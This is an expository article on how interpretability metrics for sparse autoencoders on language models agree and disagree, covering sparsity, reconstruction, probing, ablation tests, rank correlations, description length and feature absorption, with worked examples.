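# Agreement and disagreement among interpretability metrics when ranking models and sparse dictionaries

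## What is ranked, and by which scores

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They rank whole networks by how easily people can understand their parts, and they also rank the tools that split a network's internal states into parts. The most common of these tools is the sparse dictionary, and around ten scores for sparse dictionaries are now in regular use.

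### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries, called neurons. An obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts on which its value is large and look for what they share. Often they share nothing, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no evident connection.

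The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to a mix of concepts is the superposition hypothesis, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) give as motivation in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. According to this hypothesis, a network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. Because there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, and the concepts interfere with one another a little. The network can tolerate this interference because only a few concepts are active on any one input. Each neuron responds to every concept whose direction has a positive component along it.

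A sparse dictionary tries to undo this. It is a learned set of directions, far more numerous than the neurons, of which a few at a time add up to something close to the original activation:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that entry is active, which is zero for most entries. Each entry is called a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small, which is 4 to 32 times the length of the activation. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one concept. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues add that the method does not depend on the superposition hypothesis being true, because a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be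 useful anyway.

### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

The commonest way to learn a sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that someone trains on a large stock of activations from the model under study. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder compares the activation with one row of weights per latent, adds an offset, and sets any negative result to zero (this last step is the ReLU function). The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and sums. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

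$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. No human labels are used.

Researchers want few latents to be active, but a count has no useful gradient, so the original SAE design penalises the sum of the latents' values instead. This penalty makes the SAE underestimate those values, an effect called shrinkage. For example, if a dictionary has a single latent, the right answer is 1, and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is smallest when the latent outputs 1/2, even though an output of 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers prevent this by fixing each direction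 at length one.

Much of the work since has gone into better ways of settling which latents are active. Six types turn up again and again in the rankings:

- ReLU SAEs are the design above: a latent is active whenever its value comes out positive, and the penalty holds the number down.
- Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to determine whether a latent is active and another to estimate how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the first part.
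- TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models, keep the *k* largest latents on each input and drop the penalty altogether.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs, *k* per input on average, so that one input may use a single latent and another more than eighty.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold, below which its value becomes zero, and penalise the actual count of active latents.
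- Matryoshka SAEs require the first few hundred latents, say, to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full width.

Some of these SAEs are closely related. A Gated SAE whose two parts share weights is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE with a different training loss. A BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE after training, when a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that the result for one text does not depend on the other texts in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026, a survey of the field). In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) got around JumpReLU's missing gradient by estimating how the average loss over many inputs changes as a threshold moves.

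Unlike the other methods, Matryoshka training changes the loss and leaves the choice of activation rule open. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) designed it to reduce feature splitting, where one concept breaks into several narrower latents, and feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent captures instead.

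### Scores close to the training objective

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. With a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, the trainer sets L0 directly. With the penalised types, the trainer has to try several values of $\lambda$ and measure the resulting L0, which makes it awkward to compare dictionaries at exactly equal L0.

Reconstruction error is the squared difference between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over many inputs. Raw values depend on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always guessing the average activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Other papers report the same idea as the share of variance left unexplained.

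Loss recovered puts the reconstruction back into the language model. Language models learn to predict the next token, and their own loss (cross-entropy) measures how badly they do it. Researchers take this loss three times: with the model untouched ($H_{\mathrm{orig}}$), with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the real activation ($H^*$), and with the activation set to zero ($H_0$). Then

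$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

If the model's loss were 2.0 when untouched, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, loss recovered would be (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95%. A dictionary that always outputs zero gets 0%, and one that reconstructs perfectly gets 100%.

High scores on this measure are less impressive than they look, because setting an activation to zero in the middle of a network can ruin its predictions, and almost anything beats that baseline. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 that scored 98.2%. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

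Loss recovered belongs in this group, although it is not part of the usual training loss, because it measures fidelity to the original model, as reconstruction error does. It weights errors by how much they matter to prediction, which can change a ranking. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU dictionaries at all three sparsity levels tested, but disturbed the model's predictions less at only one.

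Sparsity and fidelity trade off, because a dictionary can reconstruct an activation more accurately when it uses more features. Papers therefore train each type of dictionary at several sparsity levels and plot the best fidelity at each L0. This curve is called the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. Until recently, calling one type better mostly meant that its curve lay above the others.

### Scores of single latents

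The automated-explanation score measures how well a short description predicts a latent's behaviour. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight measures, computes it on 1,000 latents drawn at random from the dictionary, leaving out any that never activate. For each latent, a language model sees passages that activate it, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. A language model then receives the description and fourteen unmarked passages: two that activate the latent most strongly, two more drawn in proportion to activation strength, and ten drawn at random. It predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is its accuracy, averaged over latents.

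A high value means that the descriptions let the judge pick out the right passages. But most latents are inactive on most text, so a judge that answered "no" to all fourteen would still be right about ten times, or 71%. Descriptions can also score well when they are too broad. Gao and colleagues recount a case from earlier work, which used a different version of the score. The unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every use of "stop" scored highly.

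Sparse probing measures how well a few latents can identify a concept that people have chosen. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states. In *k*-sparse probing, the classifier may use only the *k* latents whose average value differs most between texts that have the concept and texts that lack it. SAEBench runs 35 yes-or-no tasks from five sources: professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of a text, the programming language of a piece of code, and news topics. The score is the probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen. At *k* = 1, the setting most papers report, a high score means that one latent in the dictionary tracks the concept closely. At *k* = 5, the concept may be spread over several latents. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 tasks and fits the classifier more carefully.

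Automated explanation scores latents sampled from the whole dictionary, whatever concept each one represents. Probing tests only for concepts on a list, so latents that represent other concepts well do not raise the dictionary's score.

### Tests of use

The remaining scores involve changing something. The experimenter deletes or alters latents and checks that the intended effect follows and that little else does.

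Spurious correlation removal (SCR) comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, who automated an earlier procedure in which a person picked the latents to delete. Take biographies of professors and nurses, and train a probe to tell the professions apart on a set in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The probe will lean on gender as well as profession. Now find the latents most tied to gender. The measure for latent $a$ is

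$$I(a) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\mathrm{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{neg}})$$

where $P$ is the direction of a second probe, trained on gender. The first factor is how far the latent's direction moves that probe, and the second is how much more active the latent is, on average, on texts of one gender than on texts of the other. Set the top few latents to zero, and test the profession probe on a balanced set, where gender is no help:

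$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

$A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the profession. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a score of 1 means the deletion recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and a score of 0 means it recovered none. The score is negative when the deletion lowers the biased probe's accuracy.

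Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) requires a dataset with several classes, but no built-in bias. If the classes are professions, TPP trains one probe for each, deletes the latents most tied to one profession, such as dentists, and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. If the dentist probe loses 30 points and the others lose 5 on average, dentists contribute 0.25. The score is the average over professions, so a high value means that each class is represented by separate latents. The formula in the SAEBench paper takes accuracy after deletion minus accuracy before, which would make a good dictionary's score negative. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* states the formula in terms of accuracy lost, which matches the sign of published values.

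Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the experimenter deletes. SAEBench tests deletions of 5 to 500 latents and emphasizes the results for 20.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether a dictionary separates the different facts a model has learned about an entity. The evaluator encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies the values of certain latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. A trained binary mask selects which latents to copy. If they carry only the country, the model will now output Japan as the country of Paris but still output French as its language. The cause score measures whether the target attribute changed, the isolation score measures whether the others stayed the same, and the overall score is the mean of the two. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that learns its own directions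 from the labelled examples. It scored 0.87, so a dictionary's score is better compared with 0.87 than with 1.

The unlearning score measures how well a dictionary can remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The experimenters find latents that are active on hazardous biology texts and rarely active on Wikipedia, then set them to a large negative value whenever they activate. They try a range of settings, discard any that push accuracy on unrelated exam questions below 99%, and keep the one that most reduces accuracy on hazardous-biology questions. A larger reduction gives a higher score.

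Steering scores vary more from paper to paper. The shared method is to add a multiple of one latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text, then rate whether the text shows the concept. The rating usually also covers whether the text is still fluent and does what the user wanted, because adding a large enough multiple of any direction ruins the text. A high score means that the direction brings out the concept without that damage.

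These groups of scores also differ in which parts of the dictionary they test. Sparse probing and automated explanation use only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The tests of use also involve the decoder, which sets the direction each latent adds. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the decoder of a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so that every latent added some other latent's direction. Accuracy in five-latent probing went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the automated-explanation score stayed at 0.790, but SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290.

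### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same candidates. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Two versions are common.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. For each pair of candidates, check whether both scores put the same one ahead. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, among $n$ candidates without ties,

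$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Spearman's rho uses the distance $d_i$ between candidate $i$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose one score ranks five dictionaries, A to E, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them as 2, 1, 4, 5, 3. The two rankings order three of the ten pairs differently (A and B, C and E, D and E) and the other seven the same way, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. For rho, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 8, half of which comes from E, so rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The same two rankings therefore give different values of tau and rho, which matters when one paper reports tau and another reports rho.

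Tau is easier to interpret. A value of 0.4 means that the two scores agree on 70% of pairs, compared with an average of 50% for random orderings. With only five candidates, that is weak evidence that the scores agree beyond chance. Five items have 120 possible orders, and 29 of them differ from any given order on three or fewer of the ten pairs, so a score that ordered the dictionaries at random would reach 0.4 or better about one time in four.

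Lower values are better for L0 and reconstruction error, but higher values are better for most other scores, so some scales must be reversed before comparing rankings. Measured agreement also depends on which candidates are ranked. Karvonen and colleagues note in the SAEBench paper that many of their measures correlate strongly with sparsity. Two scores that both vary with L0 will appear to agree on a collection whose L0 runs from 20 to 1,000, but may not agree among dictionaries of equal L0.

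### What a disagreement could mean

If interpretability were one quantity and each score measured it fairly, the scores should rank dictionaries in the same order, apart from noise. If the rankings differ, it could be because of noise, because some scores measure interpretability poorly, or because interpretability is more than one quantity.

Noise alone may be enough to reorder candidates that are close in quality. Automated explanation uses a random sample of latents and a language model's guesses, probes vary slightly between training runs, and training the same type of dictionary from two random starting points gives different dictionaries.

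Another is that a score is invalid, meaning it responds to something other than what its users take it to measure. Repeating the measurement won't reveal this because, as Chanin points out, a score can be stable and separate dictionaries cleanly while still measuring the wrong thing.

The last possibility is that the scores measure different properties. Two scores might both be stable and fair, one measuring how easily people can describe latents and the other how cleanly an experimenter can delete a concept, and a dictionary might do well on one and poorly on the other. In that case there is no single correct ranking, and the ranking to use depends on which property a given user needs.

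A low tau or rho can result from any of the three causes, or from several at once, and telling them apart takes further evidence. Disagreement from noise shrinks when researchers average over more runs. An invalid score should fail on test cases where the right answer is known in advance. Disagreement that remains after both checks is the best evidence that the scores measure different quantities, but this evidence is hard to get because the true concepts inside a real language model are unknown.

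Two scores can also agree because both are insensitive to the same flaw. Chanin's shuffled dictionary scored almost the same as the intact one on both sparse probing and automated explanation, so neither score revealed that the decoder was scrambled.

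## What equal sparsity and equal error leave undecided

A dictionary's position on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier is given by its L0 and reconstruction error. Simple geometry shows that a dictionary can have near-perfect values of both and still be useless, and that two dictionaries with the same values can suit different tasks.

### A perfect score for a useless dictionary

Take a TopK dictionary that keeps one latent per input, and ignore the constant $b$. Give every latent a direction of length one, and let the encoder use the same direction as the decoder. The value of latent $i$ on an activation $x$ is then $\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the activation and the latent's direction. The largest value belongs to the latent whose direction lies nearest, so TopK keeps that one. The decoder outputs a vector of length $\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$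 along it, which leaves an error of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

The share of the activation that the dictionary misses therefore depends only on the angle to the nearest latent. In two dimensions, with eight evenly spaced directions, every activation is within 22.5 degrees of a latent, so the dictionary misses at most 14.6%. With a hundred directions, the largest angle is 1.8 degrees and the dictionary misses at most 0.1%. As the number of directions grows, the error approaches zero while L0 stays at 1.

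This dictionary explains nothing, because an active latent means only that the activation points roughly in that latent's direction, which anyone could have read off the activation itself. A French legal text would activate one latent and a French poem another, with nothing in the dictionary to show that both are French. Gao and colleagues raise this case in a footnote and call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They also point out that, in the limit of infinite width, a TopK dictionary with their starting weights is optimal before training begins. Its directions are still random then, so a dictionary that has learned nothing about the network can get a perfect frontier score.

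A dictionary that could reconstruct every possible direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions to within 10% error would need more than 10^380 latents, so nobody will ever train one. Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on random noise of that dimension, and error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on real GPT-2 activations. Doubling the width thus removes about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on GPT-2, which suggests that at practical widths most of the gain comes from structure in the activations. A wider dictionary still has some advantage, because it has more latents to choose from and so reaches a low error more easily. Gao and colleagues consider comparisons of error across widths unfair for this reason.

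### When a mixed latent wins

Holding the width fixed doesn't remove the problem, because the frontier can favour latents that mix concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a simplified world in which an activation is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present. The directions all have length one and stand at right angles to each other. If every latent carries exactly one concept, then

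$$\text{L0} + \text{error} = \text{average number of concepts present}$$

because each occurrence of a concept costs either one active latent or, if the dictionary has no latent for it, one unit of squared error.

Suppose French appears on 10% of inputs, legal text on 10%, and both together on 8%, and the dictionary has only one latent. If the latent stands for French, L0 is 0.10 and the error is 0.10, from the legal text it doesn't capture. If the latent's direction is the sum of the two concepts and its threshold is set so that it activates only when both are present, L0 is 0.08 and the error is 0.04, from the inputs that have just one of them. The mixed latent therefore has both lower L0 and lower error.

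Mencattini and colleagues prove more generally that requiring purer latents can never improve the best L0 available at a given error. This follows almost from the definitions, since an extra requirement only narrows the choice of dictionaries. It is harder to determine how much L0 must rise. The increase can be zero, and in their model it depends mainly on how often concepts occur together. They present the model's right angles and all-or-nothing combinations of concepts as simplifications and do not claim that real activations obey the exact formula. Pressure towards fewer active latents is also the usual explanation of feature absorption in trained dictionaries.

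The result gives a way to check interpretability scores. A score that tracks purity should show the frontier getting worse as the required purity rises. On public dictionaries for Gemma and GPT-2, no widely used score clearly passed this check, and automated explanation, one of the most resource-intensive, did worse than far simpler measures.

### Same sparsity, same error, different readouts

Neither of these arguments rules out using the frontier to rank dictionaries at different points on it without a tie-break. A more direct objection comes from comparing two dictionaries at the same point. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks what a linear readout can recover from the reconstructed activations. A linear readout is a set of weights fitted to predict some target from the activation, with a ridge penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small. Deshpande fits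 one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstruction, then measures how much their predictions differ.

His example has two inputs and two dimensions. The activation is (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. Reconstruction A stretches the first to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B stretches the second to (0, 1.5). Each uses one latent per input and has a total squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. The target for task 1 is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, and task 2 swaps them. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and two inputs, a readout fit to either task predicts $s^2/(s^2+1)$ on the input whose target is 1, where $s$ is the length of the activation on that input, and 0 on the other input.

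| | L0 | Squared error | Prediction, task 1 | Prediction, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A changes the task 1 readout and leaves task 2 unchanged, and B does the reverse. The change is about 0.19 in both cases, or 0.037 squared, so A and B also tie on the average over the two tasks. The only way to rank them is to decide which task matters more.

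A reconstruction that changes a prediction can make it better or worse. On task 1, A's prediction is closer than the original's to the correct answer of 1, because stretching the activation offsets the penalty on the weights. If A instead rebuilt the first activation as (0.5, 0), the squared error would still be 0.25, but the prediction would fall from the original's 0.50 to 0.20. The example depends on the penalty, because without it a refitted readout could rescale its weights and undo the stretch completely.

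For larger cases, Deshpande collects the changes for all possible targets into a matrix. If $M_A$ is the matrix for reconstruction A and $y$ is a target, the squared change in the readout is $y^\top M_A\, y$. In the example,

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.037 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.037 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_A - M_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.037 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.037 \end{pmatrix}$$

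The eigenvalues of the difference, which here are its diagonal entries, determine whether the ranking of A and B can depend on the task. If none is negative, B changes every readout no more than A does, so B is at least as good on every task. If some are positive and some negative, A is better on at least one task and B on at least one other. Any single score built from these readouts then weights the tasks in some way, whether or not its designer chose the weights deliberately.

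Minimising reconstruction error favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Suppose a dictionary has to drop one of two directions, with total squared lengths of 9 and 1 across the inputs, and the ridge term is 1. Dropping the large direction adds 9 to the squared error, and dropping the small one adds 1. The corresponding readout losses are (9/10)² = 0.81 and (1/2)² = 0.25. Their ratio is smaller because a readout gains little from a signal that is already easy to read. If all tasks count equally, keeping the large direction is better by both measures. But if tasks that need the small direction count more than 3.24 times as much, keeping that one is better by the readout measure. Deshpande proves that, when the only restriction is on the number of directions, weighting tasks equally always gives the same order as reconstruction error. The two measures can therefore disagree only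 if tasks are weighted unequally or if something that this simplification leaves out, such as sparsity, affects the order.

The amount by which the rankings can differ is also limited. For a fixed penalty and activations of bounded size, the readouts change by at most a constant times the squared error, so the change goes to zero as reconstruction becomes perfect. The bound is loose, since in the two-dimensional example it allows a change of 1.56 and the actual change is 0.037.

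The proposition shows that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur among trained dictionaries. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 latents and about 31 active per token. In each pair, one dictionary was trained with the usual loss and the other with an added term that penalised changes in the readouts. The added term cut those changes by 10.6–11.4%, with reconstruction error equal to within 0.3%. Every difference matrix had both positive and negative eigenvalues. Of the random targets, 67–69% clearly favoured the dictionaries trained with the added term, 9–10% clearly favoured the ordinary ones, and the rest were too close to call.

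So dictionaries with equal error can differ somewhat in practice, although the difference of a tenth came from a loss designed to produce it, and two ordinary dictionaries may differ by less. Random targets are also not concepts that anyone cares about. Results on more familiar tests were mixed. With the new reconstructions, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were 1–3% closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions). But the model was 0.9–2.4 percentage points less accurate at completing a sentence with the right one of two names. In a single matched pair of dictionaries on Pythia, another open language model, five-latent probing was very slightly worse with the new dictionary.

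### Counting bits instead

When equal sparsity and equal error don't settle the ranking, a better single measure might. The main candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write the activations down using the dictionary. Ramirez and Sapiro applied the idea to sparse models in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), where the best model describes the data and its own parameters in the fewest bits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed using it to choose the width of a dictionary for a neural network. On synthetic data, dictionaries with the true number of directions gave the best trade-off between error and total information. Anthropic's researchers had not found the effect in a real model, and they asked readers to treat the notes as preliminary.

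Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked it out for SAEs. Imagine sending an activation to someone who already has the decoder. The message has to name each active latent and give its value. With $B$ bits per value and $D$ latents in the dictionary, the cost is at most about

$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 D)$$

A public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits, to describe each token. Each active latent needs 7 bits for its value and 14.6 to identify which latent it is. Sending all 768 neurons at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, but that is exact, while the dictionary captures only 93% of the variance.

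The formula penalizes width, which L0 does not. An extreme case is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, a finite version of the infinitely wide dictionary. Identifying one latent then takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits, but they multiply the 1,999 by the 7 bits for the value, where their own formula adds them. The sum is 2,006 bits, which is more than the ordinary dictionary needs but much less than sending the raw neurons would take.

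To choose among real dictionaries, they set a maximum error, train several dictionaries that meet it, round the latents' values as coarsely as that limit allows, and pick the dictionary with the shortest code. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments or blurry patterns, and very wide and sparse ones learned near-copies of whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest code fell between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The result is appealing, but it comes from one small image dataset, and the evidence that strokes are more interpretable is how the pictures look.

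Description length can also favor a different dictionary than sparsity does. In the earlier example, French and legal text each appear on 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have two latents, one per concept, or three, for French alone, legal alone, and French legal text. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly. The table applies the description length formulas from Ayonrinde and colleagues to two levels of overlap between the concepts.

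| Inputs with both concepts | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance level) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is lower with three latents in both rows. Description length is lower with two latents when the concepts overlap only by chance, and with three when they usually occur together. Minimizing it therefore limits feature splitting but doesn't rule it out. In the second row, the dictionary with the lower description length contains a mixed latent and is worse by the purity measure of Mencattini and colleagues. Someone who wants to find all French text would probably also consider it worse, since they would need two latents to do so.

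One of the criterion's several assumptions is that sending the dictionary takes no bits. This is harmless in the GPT-2 example, where 25,000 directions of 768 numbers at 7 bits each, spread over a billion tokens, add about 0.13 bits per token. The assumption fails for a dictionary that memorises its training data. A lookup table with one latent for each of a billion training tokens would need only 37 bits per token to identify the right entry and give its value, and it would score better than every real SAE. Counting the bits in the table adds 5,376 bits per token and rules it out. Measuring error on new data, which the table can't reconstruct, also rules it out.

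Ayonrinde and colleagues also assume independent additivity, meaning that a reader can understand each latent without knowing which others are active. This lets them add up the bits latent by latent. The total depends on the code, so changing the code can change which dictionary needs the fewest bits. Suppose animals appear on 20% of inputs and half of those are birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.938 bits. A code that sends "animal" first, and "bird" only if there is an animal, takes 0.922 bits but has a higher L0.

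Comparing dictionaries by description length also requires choosing how much error to accept and how to measure it. Deshpande's reconstructions A and B have mirror-image codes, with the same number of active latents and the same values, so they take the same number of bits. Their squared errors are also equal, so description length can't separate them. A user who cares about only one of the two tasks would still have to look at the readouts to choose between them.

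## Feature absorption and splitting in sparser and wider dictionaries

Dictionaries that activate fewer latents score better on both L0 and description length. A dictionary can do this by leaving a latent inactive on some inputs where its concept is present, as happens in feature absorption. Training for sparsity can therefore lower a dictionary's score on any test of whether a latent tracks its concept.

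### Deriving absorption

Suppose 10% of all tokens start with S and 2% of all tokens are the word "snake". The model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two orthogonal unit vectors and adds them on every "snake" token. A dictionary with one latent per concept reconstructs these representations exactly, with an L0 of 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12.

Suppose we add the S direction to the snake latent's direction and change the S latent's encoder so that the S latent stays inactive on "snake". The reconstruction is still exact, because the snake latent now supplies both directions.

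| | Share of tokens | Active latents, separate | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other S-words | 8% | S | S |
| "snake" | 2% | S and snake | snake |
| Everything else | 90% | none | none |
| **L0** | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| **S latent's recall** | | 100% | 80% |

The absorbed dictionary has the same error and a lower L0, so it scores better on the sparsity–reconstruction frontier, but its S latent misses a fifth of the S-tokens. The tokens that activate this latent are all S-words, so reading through them would give no reason to suspect a gap. Description length also favors the absorbed dictionary. By the formula in the previous section, its latents take 0.544 bits per token, compared with 0.610 for the separate latents.

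Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the training loss. They let absorption vary by degree, from $\delta = 0$ (none) to $\delta = 1$ (complete). On "snake", the S latent's value is $1 - \delta$, and the snake latent adds the missing $\delta$ of the S direction. Reconstruction is exact at every $\delta$, and the average sum of the latents' values, which the sparsity penalty acts on, is

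$$0.08 + 0.02\,(2 - \delta) = 0.12 - 0.02\,\delta$$

So every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, and gradient descent can keep lowering it all the way to $\delta = 1$. In the proof, the snake latent's direction can grow longer than one, which most training code forbids. With the length fixed at one, the snake latent's value has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. Full absorption then still lowers the penalty, to 0.108, but by a smaller amount.

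Training produces the same result as the algebra. Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE four latents and four artificial concepts. When the concepts were independent, it recovered all four. When one concept appeared only alongside another (its parent), the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and left the other two concepts intact. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 with both concepts at full strength, and dropped to zero when the parent was weaker. They call this partial absorption. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on the latents' values, also learned an absorbed pair, because any latent it doesn't need for one concept can reduce the error elsewhere.

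The derivation also suggests why absorption should depend on dictionary width. A dictionary too narrow to have a snake latent cannot absorb the S direction into it. If a wider dictionary adds latents for four more S-words, each covering 1% of tokens, and all four absorb the S direction, the S latent's recall falls from 80% to 40%.

### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues looked for the effect in real models using the task of identifying a token's first letter. Most of their work used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

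For example, in a layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", a word the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its direction is about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as latent 6510's, but it is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is when active, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. Deleting latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the answer. Deleting it after removing the S component from its direction had no significant effect, so its overlap with S was not incidental.

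To count such cases, they used a fixed procedure:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, and test on tokens held out from training.
2. Find the letter's main latents, starting with the best one and adding another whenever it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is inactive.
4. Estimate how much deleting each active latent would hurt the model's spelling of the token. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect is at least slightly aligned with the probe and leads the next latent by a clear margin.

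"A is for Absorption" defines the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe gets right. The rate was higher in sparser and wider dictionaries, and above zero in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting examples, and the paper reports that a range of values would give similar results. It describes the rate as an underestimate, since the metric misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token, and deleting latents at the original token has little effect.

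First-letter latents have high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and about 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter. Rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, while others did best at an L0 of 30–50. No dictionary matched the linear probe. Editing latents to change the predicted letter worked best at an L0 of 75–150. So even within this narrow task, the best dictionary depends on the letter and on whether the latents are used to read the model or to change it.

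### How SAEBench changed the measurement

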